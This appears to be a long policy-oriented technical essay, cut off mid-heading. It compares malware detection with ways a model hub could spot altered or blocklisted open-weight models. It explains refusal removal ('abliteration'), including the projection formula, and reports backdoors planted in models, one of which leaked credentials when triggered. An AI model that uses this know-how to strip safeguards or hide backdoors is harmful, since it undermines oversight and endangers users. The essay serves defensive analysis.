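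1. For 64 weeks, from September 2023 to December 2024, they gathered files that someone had just submitted to VirusTotal for the first time.
2. They checked the antivirus verdicts again later. If no product flagged a file at least 30 days after its submission, they labeled it harmless. If five or more unrelated products flagged it, they labeled it malicious. They discarded everything in between.
3. They removed near-duplicates within each week, using a TLSH distance of 30 or less.
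4. They drew 50,500 files from each week, half of them malicious.
5. They used the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing, so the classifier never saw the future.

The classifier combined many small decision trees. It caught 94.48 percent of the malware in the test set and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless files. Leaving out the doubtful files in step 2 made the test easier than real use. Malware is also usually rarer in practice than in the test set. If one file in a hundred were malicious, about half of the alarms at this setting would be false.

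They also tested the classifier on malware from families missing from the training data, and on a "challenge set" of malicious files that every product on VirusTotal had missed at first. The table uses two measures. ROC AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. PR AUC summarizes what share of alarms are correct as the threshold falls, and it depends heavily on how rare the malware is.

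| Malicious files in the test | Number | ROC AUC | PR AUC | PR AUC from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| New families | 2,709 | Not given | 0.899 | 0.009 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.954 | 0.572 | 0.02 |

Joyce and colleagues conclude that the classifier does clearly worse on new families. Some of that drop comes from the measure, because each test used the same 303,000 harmless files and the new families added few malicious ones. The classifier scored 0.899 where guessing would give 0.009, which suggests that most new families still resembled older malware. On the challenge set, which was much harder, it scored a harmless file above a malicious one about 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent in the ordinary test.

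Another classifier, trained to name the family of a malicious file, was right only 68 percent of the time when choosing among 2,358 families. A blocklist of particular models likewise has to identify which model a file contains.

### How classifiers age

Malware and harmless software both change, so a classifier's training data gradually becomes less representative of current files, which researchers call concept drift. Tests hide this problem when the training data mixes old and new files. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such mixing inflated the results of Android malware classifiers.

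In *EXE-Bench* (2026), Ponte, Gibert and colleagues trained 30 classifiers on about 600,000 programs from 2017 or earlier, then tested them on other programs from that collection and on 125,921 programs dated between January 2019 and April 2022. *AsmRAG* (2026) covers a smaller shift in time, from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. Both report F1 scores, which combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

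| Classifier | Earlier test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER features (Ponte and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes (Ponte and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| EMBER classifier (*AsmRAG*) | 0.948 | 0.905 |
| AsmRAG, which looks up similar code in known samples (*AsmRAG*) | 0.968 | 0.951 |

Two classifiers that performed equally well at first therefore performed very differently a few years later. Age probably doesn't explain the whole drop in EXE-Bench, because the later programs came from a different collection with its own mixture of files. Their dates came from timestamps in the programs, which malware authors can forge. The scores of the best classifiers also rose and fell from one four-month period to the next instead of declining steadily.

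Retraining is the usual remedy, and the decision trees took only four minutes to train once the researchers had extracted the features. The trees were also more robust to deliberate changes than most of the neural networks. Ponte and colleagues altered 5,000 malicious files without changing how the files behaved, mostly by adding material, and combined the detection rates into a robustness score from 0 to 1. The trees scored 0.80, MalConv 0.18 and a classifier that treats programs as pictures 0.01. The test left out packed files, which Aghakhani and colleagues found can also mislead classifiers.

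### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Could a sufficiently clever program avoid all these errors? Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist, showed that it could not. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one, according to Konstantinou (2008), in *Metamorphic Virus*. The proof, which Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gives in a few lines, works by contradiction:

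1. Suppose there is a detector D that examines any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program C that runs D on C itself. If D answers "virus", C does nothing harmful. If D answers "not a virus", C infects other programs.
3. If D answers "virus", C never infects anything, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", C infects other programs, so it is a virus and D is wrong again.
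5. Therefore no such D can exist.

Every detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some program. It may miss a virus or flag a harmless program, and designers can partly choose which. A scanner that flags every program able to modify another would miss no virus, but it would also flag compilers, which turn source code into programs. Cohen points out that a compiler compiling a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition.

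The proof is consistent with a scanner that is wrong about one program in a billion as well as one that is wrong about half, so it doesn't show that detection is useless or even that errors are common. C is built to defeat one particular detector, and another detector could recognize it. Cohen wrote that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, and any particular scheme can be evaded by some virus. He suggested accepting both kinds of error and setting a threshold for reporting suspicious events. Evans (2017) similarly concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the impossibility result doesn't make detection hopeless.

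Cohen used the same argument to show that no program can always tell whether two programs are equivalent versions of one virus. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review later proofs of this kind, including one about detecting behavior that occurs only after a particular trigger.

None of these proofs applies directly to a weight file, because its arrays can't run a detector and act on the result. The software that loads them does a fixed calculation on an input of limited length, so in principle somebody could try every possible input. In practice there are too many, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 inputs of just ten tokens.

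### Names, tags and model cards

The easiest heuristic for a model hub is to check the name, tags and description page (the "model card") that uploaders write for their models. Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Transformer, 2026) that more than 6,500 models on the site in July had tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Heretic is a tool that removes refusals. The count leaves out any altered model whose uploader did not tag it as altered.

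In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that was described in its name as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claims that this version refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. The site also hosted other models advertised for offensive hacking, and the company didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only one.

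Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A name that advertises such a purpose is direct evidence of design, while removing refusals is weaker evidence. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". But wording may be a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 exploited known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts and, in separate tests, complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

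A rule that searches for "offensive cyber" would have caught the model that Hugging Face removed but missed the one that stayed up. One that searches for "abliterated" would have caught both, along with thousands of others, many probably too weak to matter. A hub could combine several clues, as heuristic scanners do, and send a model to a human reviewer only if its description mentions attacks, its tags mention removed refusals and its parent model is highly capable. This combined rule would still flag some tools that security professionals use to test their own networks.

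If the uploader changes the name and deletes the tags, the rule finds nothing, and the model works exactly as before. The rule is much weaker than an antivirus scanner because a virus has to copy itself to spread, while a model doesn't need any particular name. These changes do make the model harder to find by searching, but uploaders can largely solve that by sharing the new name in a chat group.

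Hashes and weight comparisons work regardless of a model's name, so a name rule is most useful for finding models that nobody has reported yet, if their uploaders advertise them.

### Predicting harm from the weights

The usual abliteration edit should leave a trace in the weights themselves. If r is the direction that it removes, scaled to length 1, an edited matrix W becomes:

W′ = W − r rᵀW

Multiplying both sides by rᵀ gives rᵀW′ = 0, so the edited matrix can no longer write in the direction r. For example, if W has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 4) and r is (1, 0), the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 4). In a real model r is a mixture of thousands of coordinates, so no row is all zeros, but a hub could calculate whether many layers write nothing in the same direction.

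This check would work without the parent model and would not depend on the uploader's honesty. Quantization would turn the exact zeros into small numbers, and a tool that removed only part of the direction would leave a fainter trace. A hub would have to test the check on ordinary models to learn its false alarm rate. Like a rule against packers, it would identify what somebody did to the file without showing that the result is dangerous.

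Researchers have mostly looked for backdoors instead, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) proposes that hubs measure how far a new fine-tune has moved from its base model. For each array of weights, the measure is the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions. If 30 percent of the original weights and 33 percent of the new ones are below some value, the gap at that value is 0.03. At both model sizes tested, the poisoned fine-tune had moved further than a clean one trained in the same way on the same data without the poisoned half. A hub doesn't have a clean version to compare against, and a harmless fine-tune with more training data may have moved just as far.

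*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) goes further and tries to identify the trigger from the difference between the weights of a suspect model and those of a trusted base model. The method ranks tokens by comparing each token's signal with the signals in a set of clean fine-tunes. The highest-ranked token was often part of the trigger, in vocabularies of 49,152 to 151,665 tokens. The method never runs the suspect model, though it runs the base model once. It needs a suitable base model and a set of clean fine-tunes, which a hub may have for popular model families.

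*Watch the Weights* (2025) also uses weight differences, but to monitor a model in operation. Its method detected a median of 100 percent of backdoor uses and 91 percent of queries about material that developers had trained models to forget. Those rates apply to individual uses of a model, so they don't show how accurately the method would sort uploaded files.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) asked language models to judge other models by reading their weights as plain text, without running any code. In all 10 attempts, OpenAI's Astra flagged a small model that had been poisoned during its original training. It flagged one poisoned by later fine-tuning in 7 of 10 attempts. The significance of these results depends on how often Astra also flags clean models.

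In a second test, Astra had to pick the malicious adapter from a pair (adapters are small sets of extra weights that modify a base model). It chose correctly in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do that well about one time in a hundred. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B got 14 right, no better than guessing. No model found the trigger or described the malicious behavior. For the fine-tuned case, Astra mostly pointed to weights connected with ending a text and concluded somebody had trained the model to stop early.

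*CANARY* (2026) is more skeptical of weight differences, which it describes as noisy and hard to interpret. Its method examines a model's internal states instead, which requires running the model.

None of this tests for hazardous abilities. No published classifier appears to predict from weights alone whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen or break into a network. Training one would require many labeled examples, but the models capable enough to cause concern come from a small number of developers. EMBER2024, by comparison, has 1.6 million malicious files from thousands of families in its training and test sets. Thousands of abliterated copies would not help much, because they descend from the same few parents, and a classifier trained on them might only learn to recognize those parents.

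## Behavioral detection and control of the machine

Packing and rewriting can hide what a program's file contains, but the program still has to do its work when it runs. Malware that steals passwords has to read them from somewhere and send them to someone. Antivirus companies can therefore watch what a program does as it runs. One way is to run a suspect file for a few minutes in a sandbox, a machine the defender owns and usually simulates, and record what the file does. Another is to use an endpoint monitor, which runs on the user's own computer, watches the programs there and can stop one that misbehaves. Both go further than emulation, which only had to expose a program's hidden code.

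A model hub could test an uploaded model for dangerous abilities before hosting it, much as antivirus software can test a program before letting it run. Antivirus software can also monitor a program while it runs, but doing something similar for a model would require somebody to watch people use it after they had downloaded it.

### Learning a program's normal behavior

A program can't open a file, start another program or use the network by itself. It has to ask the operating system, and each such request is a system call. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, used these calls to learn how a program normally behaves and to notice when it behaves differently. Their method needs no examples of malware. It works as follows:

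1. Run the program normally and record its system calls in order, ignoring the details of each request.
2. For every call, note which calls come one, two and three places later (or more, with a longer window).
3. Record a new run and count the pairs of calls that are missing from the table.
4. Divide that count by the total number of pairs in the new run.

In their example, a normal run consists of the calls open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap and close. Mmap maps a file or other data into memory, and getrlimit returns how much of a resource the program may use. This run gives the following table.

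| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Suppose a later run calls open instead of the second mmap. Four of the run's 18 pairs, such as open followed directly by open, are missing from the table, so the mismatch rate is 22 percent.

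Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a program that delivers email on Unix computers. They sent 112 messages that covered as many normal situations as they could think of, and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls. With windows of six calls, the table needed only about 1,500 entries. Other ordinary programs had mismatch rates of about 5 to 32 percent when compared with the sendmail table. Successful attacks on sendmail had lower rates, at 1.5 to 4.2 percent for two kinds of attack and only 0.3 percent for a third.

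The researchers also tested a forwarding loop, in which two accounts keep sending the same message back and forth. The loop is a mistake, not an attack, but its rate was 1.8 percent, six times that of the weakest attack. A threshold low enough to catch the weakest attack would also flag the loop.

Forrest and colleagues did not measure how often the method would raise false alarms in daily use, because they had built the table from their own test messages. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, also recorded normal behavior while real users worked. Later researchers criticized the approach for raising too many false alarms and pointed out that an attacker could imitate a program's normal sequences. Forrest and colleagues had already expected the method to miss an intruder who logs in with somebody else's password, because the programs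 that intruder runs behave normally.

### Matching the behavior of known malware

An endpoint monitor can instead look for what known malware does. Antivirus companies can't simply list a malicious program's system calls in order, because its author can easily reorder calls that don't depend on one another or add useless ones. In 2009, Kolbitsch, Milani Comparetti and colleagues, in *Effective and Efficient Malware Detection at the End Host*, presented a design that records only the dependencies:

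1. Run a malware sample in an emulator, and trace which results of system calls the program later passes to other calls.
2. Draw a graph with a point for each relevant call and a link wherever one call uses the result of another.
3. For each link, extract the instructions that turned the result into the later input, and reduce them to a formula if possible.
4. On the user's computer, log the calls of every running program. When a program makes the first call of a link, apply the formula to the result and remember the answer.
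5. If the program then passes that answer to the second call, count the link as matched. Once enough of the graph has matched, stop the program.

If a call returns 12 and the malware triples that number before passing it to the next call, the monitor checks whether the next call receives 36. A harmless program that makes the same two calls but passes on 50 doesn't match.

One of their graphs came from a variant of Agent, a Trojan, which is malware that poses as something harmless. The program decrypts a block of data hidden in its own file and writes the result over part of the Windows firewall. The graph has nine calls and ten links, and one link contains the decryption routine. A repacked copy of the program would have different bytes but should produce the same graph.

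Kolbitsch and colleagues built 44 graphs from samples of six malware families and tested them on 263 other samples from the same families. They detected 168 of these, or 64 percent. The rate was 92 percent for variants that also appeared among the samples used to build the graphs and 23 percent for other variants. It ranged by family from 90 percent for the worms Allaple and Mydoom to 10 percent for Agent, whose variants behave very differently. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers had discarded samples that did nothing interesting in their test environment.

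The monitor raised no false alarms while the researchers used five common programs, including two web browsers. But with only five programs tested, the true share of programs that cause false alarms could be as high as 45 percent. When the researchers switched off the formulas and accepted every complicated link without checking it, all five programs set off alarms, so malware and ordinary software make many of the same requests and differ in what they do with the results.

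Monitoring also slows the computer. The monitor added 2.4 percent to the running time of a compression benchmark but 39.8 percent to the time to compile a program, because compiling involved almost 5,000 system calls a second.

### How long a sandbox has to run

A sandbox can record only what a program does before the time runs out. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (*Does Every Second Count?*, 2021) ran 100,000 malicious and harmless programs for up to 15 minutes each and recorded which parts of their code ran. Of the code that ran, 98 percent had run within the first two minutes. A classifier that used only the first minute's system calls had a ROC AUC of 0.968, compared with 0.966 when it used the first ten minutes, so watching for longer didn't help.

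Companies seem to have settled on short sandbox runs. Researchers wrote a harmless program that reported back to them every ten seconds and submitted it to VirusTotal and other analysis services. The 32 sandboxes that executed it ran it for between 30 seconds and 4 minutes. At two minutes per file, one sandbox can process 720 files a day, so running the 680,000 new files that VirusTotal analyzed daily around 2020 would have taken about 950 sandboxes working around the clock. At 15 minutes per file, it would have taken about 7,100.

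The 98 percent is a share of the code that ran, and a single run typically executed only 10 to 40 percent of a program's code. If a program has 10,000 blocks of code and executes 2,000 of them in a 15-minute run, a two-minute run will execute about 1,960 of those, and neither run will show the other 8,000.

Some of the unseen code runs only under particular conditions. Blackmoon, which steals banking details, tries to insert itself into certain other programs and exits if none of them is running. About 3 percent of the malicious samples slept for more than three minutes, which is longer than most commercial sandboxes run a sample, although a few sandboxes skip such pauses. Two minutes is also too short to list all the servers that malware contacts. Küchler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the first five minutes revealed only 23.6 percent of the addresses contacted within an hour.

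### The same malware on different machines

A sandbox is also only one machine, and the same file can behave differently on another. Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, in *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, studied 7.6 million recordings that an antivirus company collected in 2018 from 5.4 million Windows computers. They counted actions such as creating a file or changing a system setting and compared the counts for the same program on different computers. The number of actions varied six times more for malware than for harmless programs, and the number of files created varied 15 times more.

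Behavior seen in a sandbox can mislead an analyst, as the worm Ramnit shows. If Ramnit starts without administrator rights on a vulnerable copy of Windows 7, it exploits a flaw to obtain them, creating many mutexes (objects that programs use to coordinate access to shared resources) in the process. Many sandboxes run Windows 7, so an analyst might take the mutexes as the sign of Ramnit and miss it on every computer where it doesn't need the exploit.

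Recording a program on several machines helps a great deal. File names collected from three computers covered an average of 90 percent of a sample's runs, and recordings beyond the fourth added little. But when Avllazagaj and colleagues grouped recordings by similarity, a third of the malware samples ended up in more than one group.

In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues measured how this affects detection. They tested three published kinds of classifier on about a million of these endpoint recordings, from 26,000 programs, allowing 1 percent of harmless programs to be flagged.

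| Where the training recordings came from | Where the test recordings came from | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Sandboxes | About 95% |
| Sandboxes | Users' computers | About 17% |
| Users' computers | Users' computers | About 49% |

Part of the drop came from the choice of files. An antivirus product applies hashes, signatures and static classifiers first, so its behavioral monitor judges only the programs that these could not classify. When the researchers adjusted the sandbox test for this, detection fell from 95 to about 60 percent. Most of the remaining drop came from differences between sandboxes and real computers. For instance, malware that recognizes a sandbox often stops early, so the classifiers learned to treat short recordings as malicious, which doesn't work on users' computers. Better training methods raised the two lower figures to only 22 and 52 percent.

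Kaya and colleagues note that standard industry tests of antivirus products routinely report detection rates above 99 percent. The two results are compatible because a product combines many methods and an industry test includes plenty of easy files. But the industry figure is of little use for judging the last stage, which matters most for new malware. If one in a hundred of the programs that reach that stage is malicious, about two in three alarms would be false at the 49 percent rate. The recordings date from 2018, and malware and products have changed since.

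### Testing a model before hosting it

A hub that ran uploaded models the way a sandbox runs programs could measure only what a model would enable somebody to do. A program that encrypts every document in a sandbox has done the harmful thing itself, whereas a model that answers a difficult question about virology has harmed nobody, and a vaccine researcher might have asked the same question.

Model testers commonly use two methods. In one, the model answers questions with known answers, such as laboratory questions that experts find hard. In the other, the model gets tools and a task on an isolated computer, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program, and testers count how often it succeeds. Anthropic used the second method when it found that GLM-5.3 exploited known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts. A hub could compare such a score with those of models it already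 hosts, and refuse any model that scored above a chosen limit.

A question set costs little to run, because a thousand short answers amount to about a million tokens. Tasks with tools cost more. If a model tries each of 100 tasks 10 times and uses 500,000 tokens per attempt, the test takes 500 million tokens, or $500 at a dollar per million. At that rate, testing the 6,500 models that had tags such as "abliterated" on Hugging Face in July would cost about $3.3 million, not including the cost of having people check the results. Casper and colleagues list testing thousands of models as an unsolved problem, because models keep arriving and differ in design, and because fine-tuning each one as part of the test requires more computation.

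#### Effort and the score

A low score may mean that the model can't do the task or that the tester didn't try hard enough. The number of attempts alone makes a large difference. A model that succeeds in 12 percent of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts 72 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some targets are easier than others, but an attacker who can try many times is still more likely to succeed than the single-attempt rate suggests.

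The tester can also give the model better instructions, more time to reason, a search tool or relevant documents. Casper and colleagues cite a model trained on data without material about biological threats that could still answer questions on the subject when researchers gave it a text containing the answers. A hub that tested this model with questions alone would have missed this ability. Casper and colleagues also cite research in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model's abilities well above those advertised.

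Refusals also distort the result. If a model declines to answer, the tester can't tell whether it knows the answer, and an abliterated copy may score far higher. A hub that tested only the original would underestimate what its users could do with it. A model may also perform below its ability in a test for other reasons.

#### Fine-tuning after the test

A malware author who changes a program after it has passed a sandbox has to distribute a new file, which can go through the sandbox again, but someone who has downloaded a model can change it on their own computer and never upload the result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that training on a few dozen examples can undo current fine-tuned safeguards in minutes. It recommends that testers have full access to the weights and fine-tune the model themselves, as an attacker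 would, to find the worst case before release.

Developers can make harmful fine-tuning harder by filtering harmful material from the training data. The institute reports that in its joint research with EleutherAI and Oxford, filtering was over ten times more effective against such fine-tuning than defenses added after training. But Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack that needs thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether difficulty finding suitable training data would stop an attacker.

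A tester can't try every kind of fine-tuning. Five learning rates, four training lengths and five datasets produce 100 versions of one model, which would cost $50,000 to test at the $500 each assumed above. Few developers seem to have tested even one. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

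A hub could reduce the work by testing a few base models thoroughly and comparing weights to find their derivatives. Kolbitsch and colleagues similarly analyzed each kind of malware once, slowly, and then quickly checked programs on users' machines against the result. Abliteration and quantization add no knowledge, so a parent model's result, measured with its refusals removed, should be a reasonable upper estimate for copies modified in these ways. It would be less reliable for a heavily retrained derivative like CodeLlama.

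### Whose machine it is

Antivirus software works for the computer's owner, who installs it, lets it read every file and stop any program, and accepts its updates. Malware therefore has to operate on a machine where a trusted monitor is already running. If the monitor detects an attack late, it can still end the program and may be able to undo some of the damage.

The person a blocklist is meant to stop runs the downloaded model on their own computer. They have no reason to install a monitor and can remove any that comes with the model. Casper and colleagues call filters on a model's inputs and outputs valuable, but say that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable them. A developer can still release a filter alongside the weights to protect ordinary users from accidents.

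| Where the software runs | Who controls the computer | Who can watch it in use |
|---|---|---|
| Any program on a home or office computer with antivirus software | The possible victim | The antivirus product, with the owner's consent |
| A model on a company's servers | The company | The company |
| A downloaded model on the user's own computer | The user | Nobody but the user |

Some companies monitor people who would prefer to avoid it. Many online games, for example, require players to run software that looks for cheating programs. Players accept this because they otherwise can't play on the company's servers. A downloaded model doesn't need its developer's servers, so the developer can't enforce monitoring by denying access.

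Developers could in theory keep some control over a model by tying it to special hardware so that it cannot run elsewhere. Casper and colleagues consider this useful at best for niche purposes, because it requires secure and highly specialized equipment. They also note that such a model would not be open-weight in the usual sense, because users could not run it independently.

#### Models that a company hosts

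A company that runs a model for users can log their requests, filter the answers and close accounts, even if the model is open-weight. The malware PROMPTSTEAL sent its requests to a Qwen model hosted on Hugging Face, so the host could have had a record of its activity. The OpenRouter figures also show that many Americans use Chinese open-weight models through hosting companies rather than on their own computers.

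Hosted monitoring has an advantage over testing in advance because the company sees what a person is trying to do. One question about a toxin may come from a student, but a hundred questions over a week, each about the next step in producing it, are much stronger evidence that someone is trying to make it. Similarly, a chain of connected system calls gives an endpoint monitor more evidence than a single call.

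The people with the most to hide can avoid this monitoring by downloading the model. Small models run on an ordinary computer, while the largest need equipment that few people own, though they can rent it. Casper and colleagues conclude that open-weight models generally can't be centrally monitored. A hub's decision to refuse an upload is therefore more like a sandbox's verdict than an endpoint monitor's, because the hub can act only before the file reaches the user.

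The possible victims of a hacker still control their own computers. If somebody uses a downloaded model to write malware, the target's antivirus software can detect the malware by its behavior, whichever model wrote it. This gives some protection against cyberattacks, limited by the detection rates above. The possible victims of a biological weapon have no comparable protection.

### Behavior and identity

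In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models on their own equipment. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they warn that somebody may have modified or repackaged a model before a company obtains it, and that fine-tuning, merging or compressing can weaken its safeguards without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. They advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

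In one recent attack, the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have noticed nothing unusual. In another attack, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. A tool such as modelDNA, which reads only a sample of the weights, might also miss a change that small.

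A hub that enforces a blocklist can't identify an uploaded model from its score on a capability test. Suppose a listed model and an uploaded model each solve 40 percent of the tasks in a cyber test. The upload could be a copy of the listed model or an unrelated model of about the same ability. If the upload solves only 25 percent, it could still be a copy that somebody quantized badly. Behavioral detection of malware has the same weakness. Variants of the Agent malware family behaved too differently for one behavior graph to cover them, while different ransomware families all encrypt documents.

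The statement is too strong if it covers every way of running a model. Tang and colleagues' trajectory method recognizes a model's family by running it. Developers can also train a model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt, which marks its origin. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute think such marks are useful, like fingerprints in a criminal investigation, though people can get around them with some effort. These methods give evidence of a model's ancestry but don't show whether anyone has tampered with it since.

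Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures to verify a model's origin. The developer signs the published file, and a company that downloads it checks the signature. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. Like DoorDash's hash checks, signatures suit a company that wants the genuine file. They do little for a blocklist, because both altered copies of a listed model and the thousands of harmless fine-tunes and conversions that other people upload to the same hub would lack the original developer's signature.

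## Cost of variants, false matches and points of enforcement

Hash lists lost most of their value against packed malware because a packer makes a new file in about a second, far faster than anyone can find and list it. People who alter model weights can also make new files cheaply, but a hub that compares weights can still trace most of those files to a listed model. The important cost is therefore that of making a copy the hub can't trace to any listed model.

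### What a variant costs

Changing a model's metadata takes no longer than copying the file, which is under a minute for 14 gigabytes on a fast disk. Quantizing takes more computation but little skill. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) covers Hugging Face models altered to remove refusals, from January 2024 to March 2026. One account in the study, belonging to a student who runs a large conversion operation, holds more than 26,000 models.

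Removing refusals is almost as easy. The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that it can take less than ten minutes. It required some knowledge of a language model's internals until late 2025, when the tool Heretic reduced it to a single command. Garcia and colleagues counted about 89 new uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month afterwards. Heretic accounted for a little over half of the later models, so production by other methods also grew, to roughly 150 a month.

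Fine-tuning also requires training data, but Casper and colleagues put the cost of a harmful fine-tune with thousands of training steps at minutes of computing and tens of dollars. Much longer training is expensive. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If a rented graphics processor sustains 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training on the 500 billion tokens that turned Llama-2-7B into CodeLlama would cost about $29,000. At the same rate, training a new model with 14 billion weights on 13 trillion tokens would cost about $1.5 million. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its larger V3 model at about $5.6 million in 2024, not counting earlier research and experiments.

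The table sets these costs beside what a hub would find if it compared the result with the listed model.

| Change to a listed model | Approximate cost | Comparison with the listed model |
|---|---|---|
| New metadata | Under a minute | Identical weights |
| Quantizing to 4 bits | Little computing or skill | Cosine about 0.998 |
| Removing refusals | Under ten minutes | Cosine probably above 0.999 |
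| Light fine-tuning | Minutes and tens of dollars | Cosine usually above 0.99 |
| 500 billion tokens of further training | About $29,000 | Cosine about 0.53, but tests that run the model still match |
| Training a new base model | $1.5 million or more | No match |

A change that takes little compute can still defeat a single test. Reordering a model's weights, for example, takes almost no compute and ruins the cosine similarity with the original, although an order-independent test still matches the copy. The costs in the table therefore apply only to a hub that uses several kinds of test.

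Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a more serious gap because the two models share no weights that a hub could compare. Somebody could start from a permitted base model, which would cost far less than training a new one. It is uncertain how much of a hazardous ability would carry over, but this probably depends on how capable the permitted model already is.

Upload speed also limits the number of variants. On a 100-megabit connection, a fine-tuned copy of 14 gigabytes takes about 19 minutes to send, so one connection can deliver about 77 a day. modelDNA takes about two minutes to read each one. By contrast, one machine can pack tens of thousands of malware files a day. An uploader could rent a server with a faster connection, but the hub can limit how much each account uploads.

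### Why there are few families

A model family is a base model and everything made from it. Few organizations start new families, even with government money. According to the National Law Review, the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI development. Stanford's AI Index, which it cites, counts 59 notable models from American organizations in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and no more than eight from any other country. Several national projects meant to reduce dependence on the two countries still use their models. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think is built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen base. About 40 percent of new derivatives on Hugging Face are built on Qwen models.

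Uncensored models are similarly concentrated. From Garcia and colleagues' figures, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen together account for roughly three quarters of them.

modelDNA's reference set has 37 base models. This isn't a census, since its authors chose widely used models and had to drop four of their original 41 because the tool couldn't read the files. But the full number of language-model families that matter to a blocklist is probably in the dozens. Malware families number in the thousands, and a single programmer can start another.

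Only the most capable model families would need entries. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, with cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. If a government had set its limit at that level, its first list might have had one entry.

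The list would soon grow, however. GLM-5.3 was available by September. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so an ability that seems exceptional today may be ordinary among open models in two years. A list with a fixed limit would then have to cover most new families, including those that millions of people use for harmless work.

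### Finding the copies

Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Many contain image, speech or other models, but the language-model families are large. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) traced 17,500 models connected with Mistral 7B. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found 146 derivatives of one of IBM's Granite 3.1 models. Only 18 came directly from that model, 13 by quantization and 5 by fine-tuning. The other 128 descended from two of the fine-tunes over several generations.

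Fine-tuned models account for 21 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, models with continued pretraining for 16 percent and quantized models for 4 percent, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). A list of the original files' hashes would miss all of these derivatives.

Uploaders often don't say what their model came from. Horwitz and colleagues wrote that over 60 percent of models have no documentation at all and fewer than 30 percent specify a parent. Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, found a model card for 67 percent of 1.86 million models. Bin Adil and Aamir repeat the usual claim that over 60 percent of models name no parent, which simplifies what Horwitz and colleagues wrote.

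An earlier survey of over 800,000 models probably explains much of the difference. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that 36 percent had no card and about 60 percent had either no card or one with no useful information about the model's origin. It estimated that fewer than 165,000 models, about a fifth, named their immediate parent. So roughly a third of models lack a card, but at least 70 percent don't identify their parent.

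A hub would therefore have to read the weights. At two minutes per repository, one machine would take 11 years to read 2.9 million repositories, and a hundred machines would take about 40 days. Horwitz and colleagues reported more than 100,000 new models a month in 2025, which five machines could have handled. A hub reading its own storage could probably work faster than modelDNA, which downloads its samples over the internet.

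### A worked example of false matches

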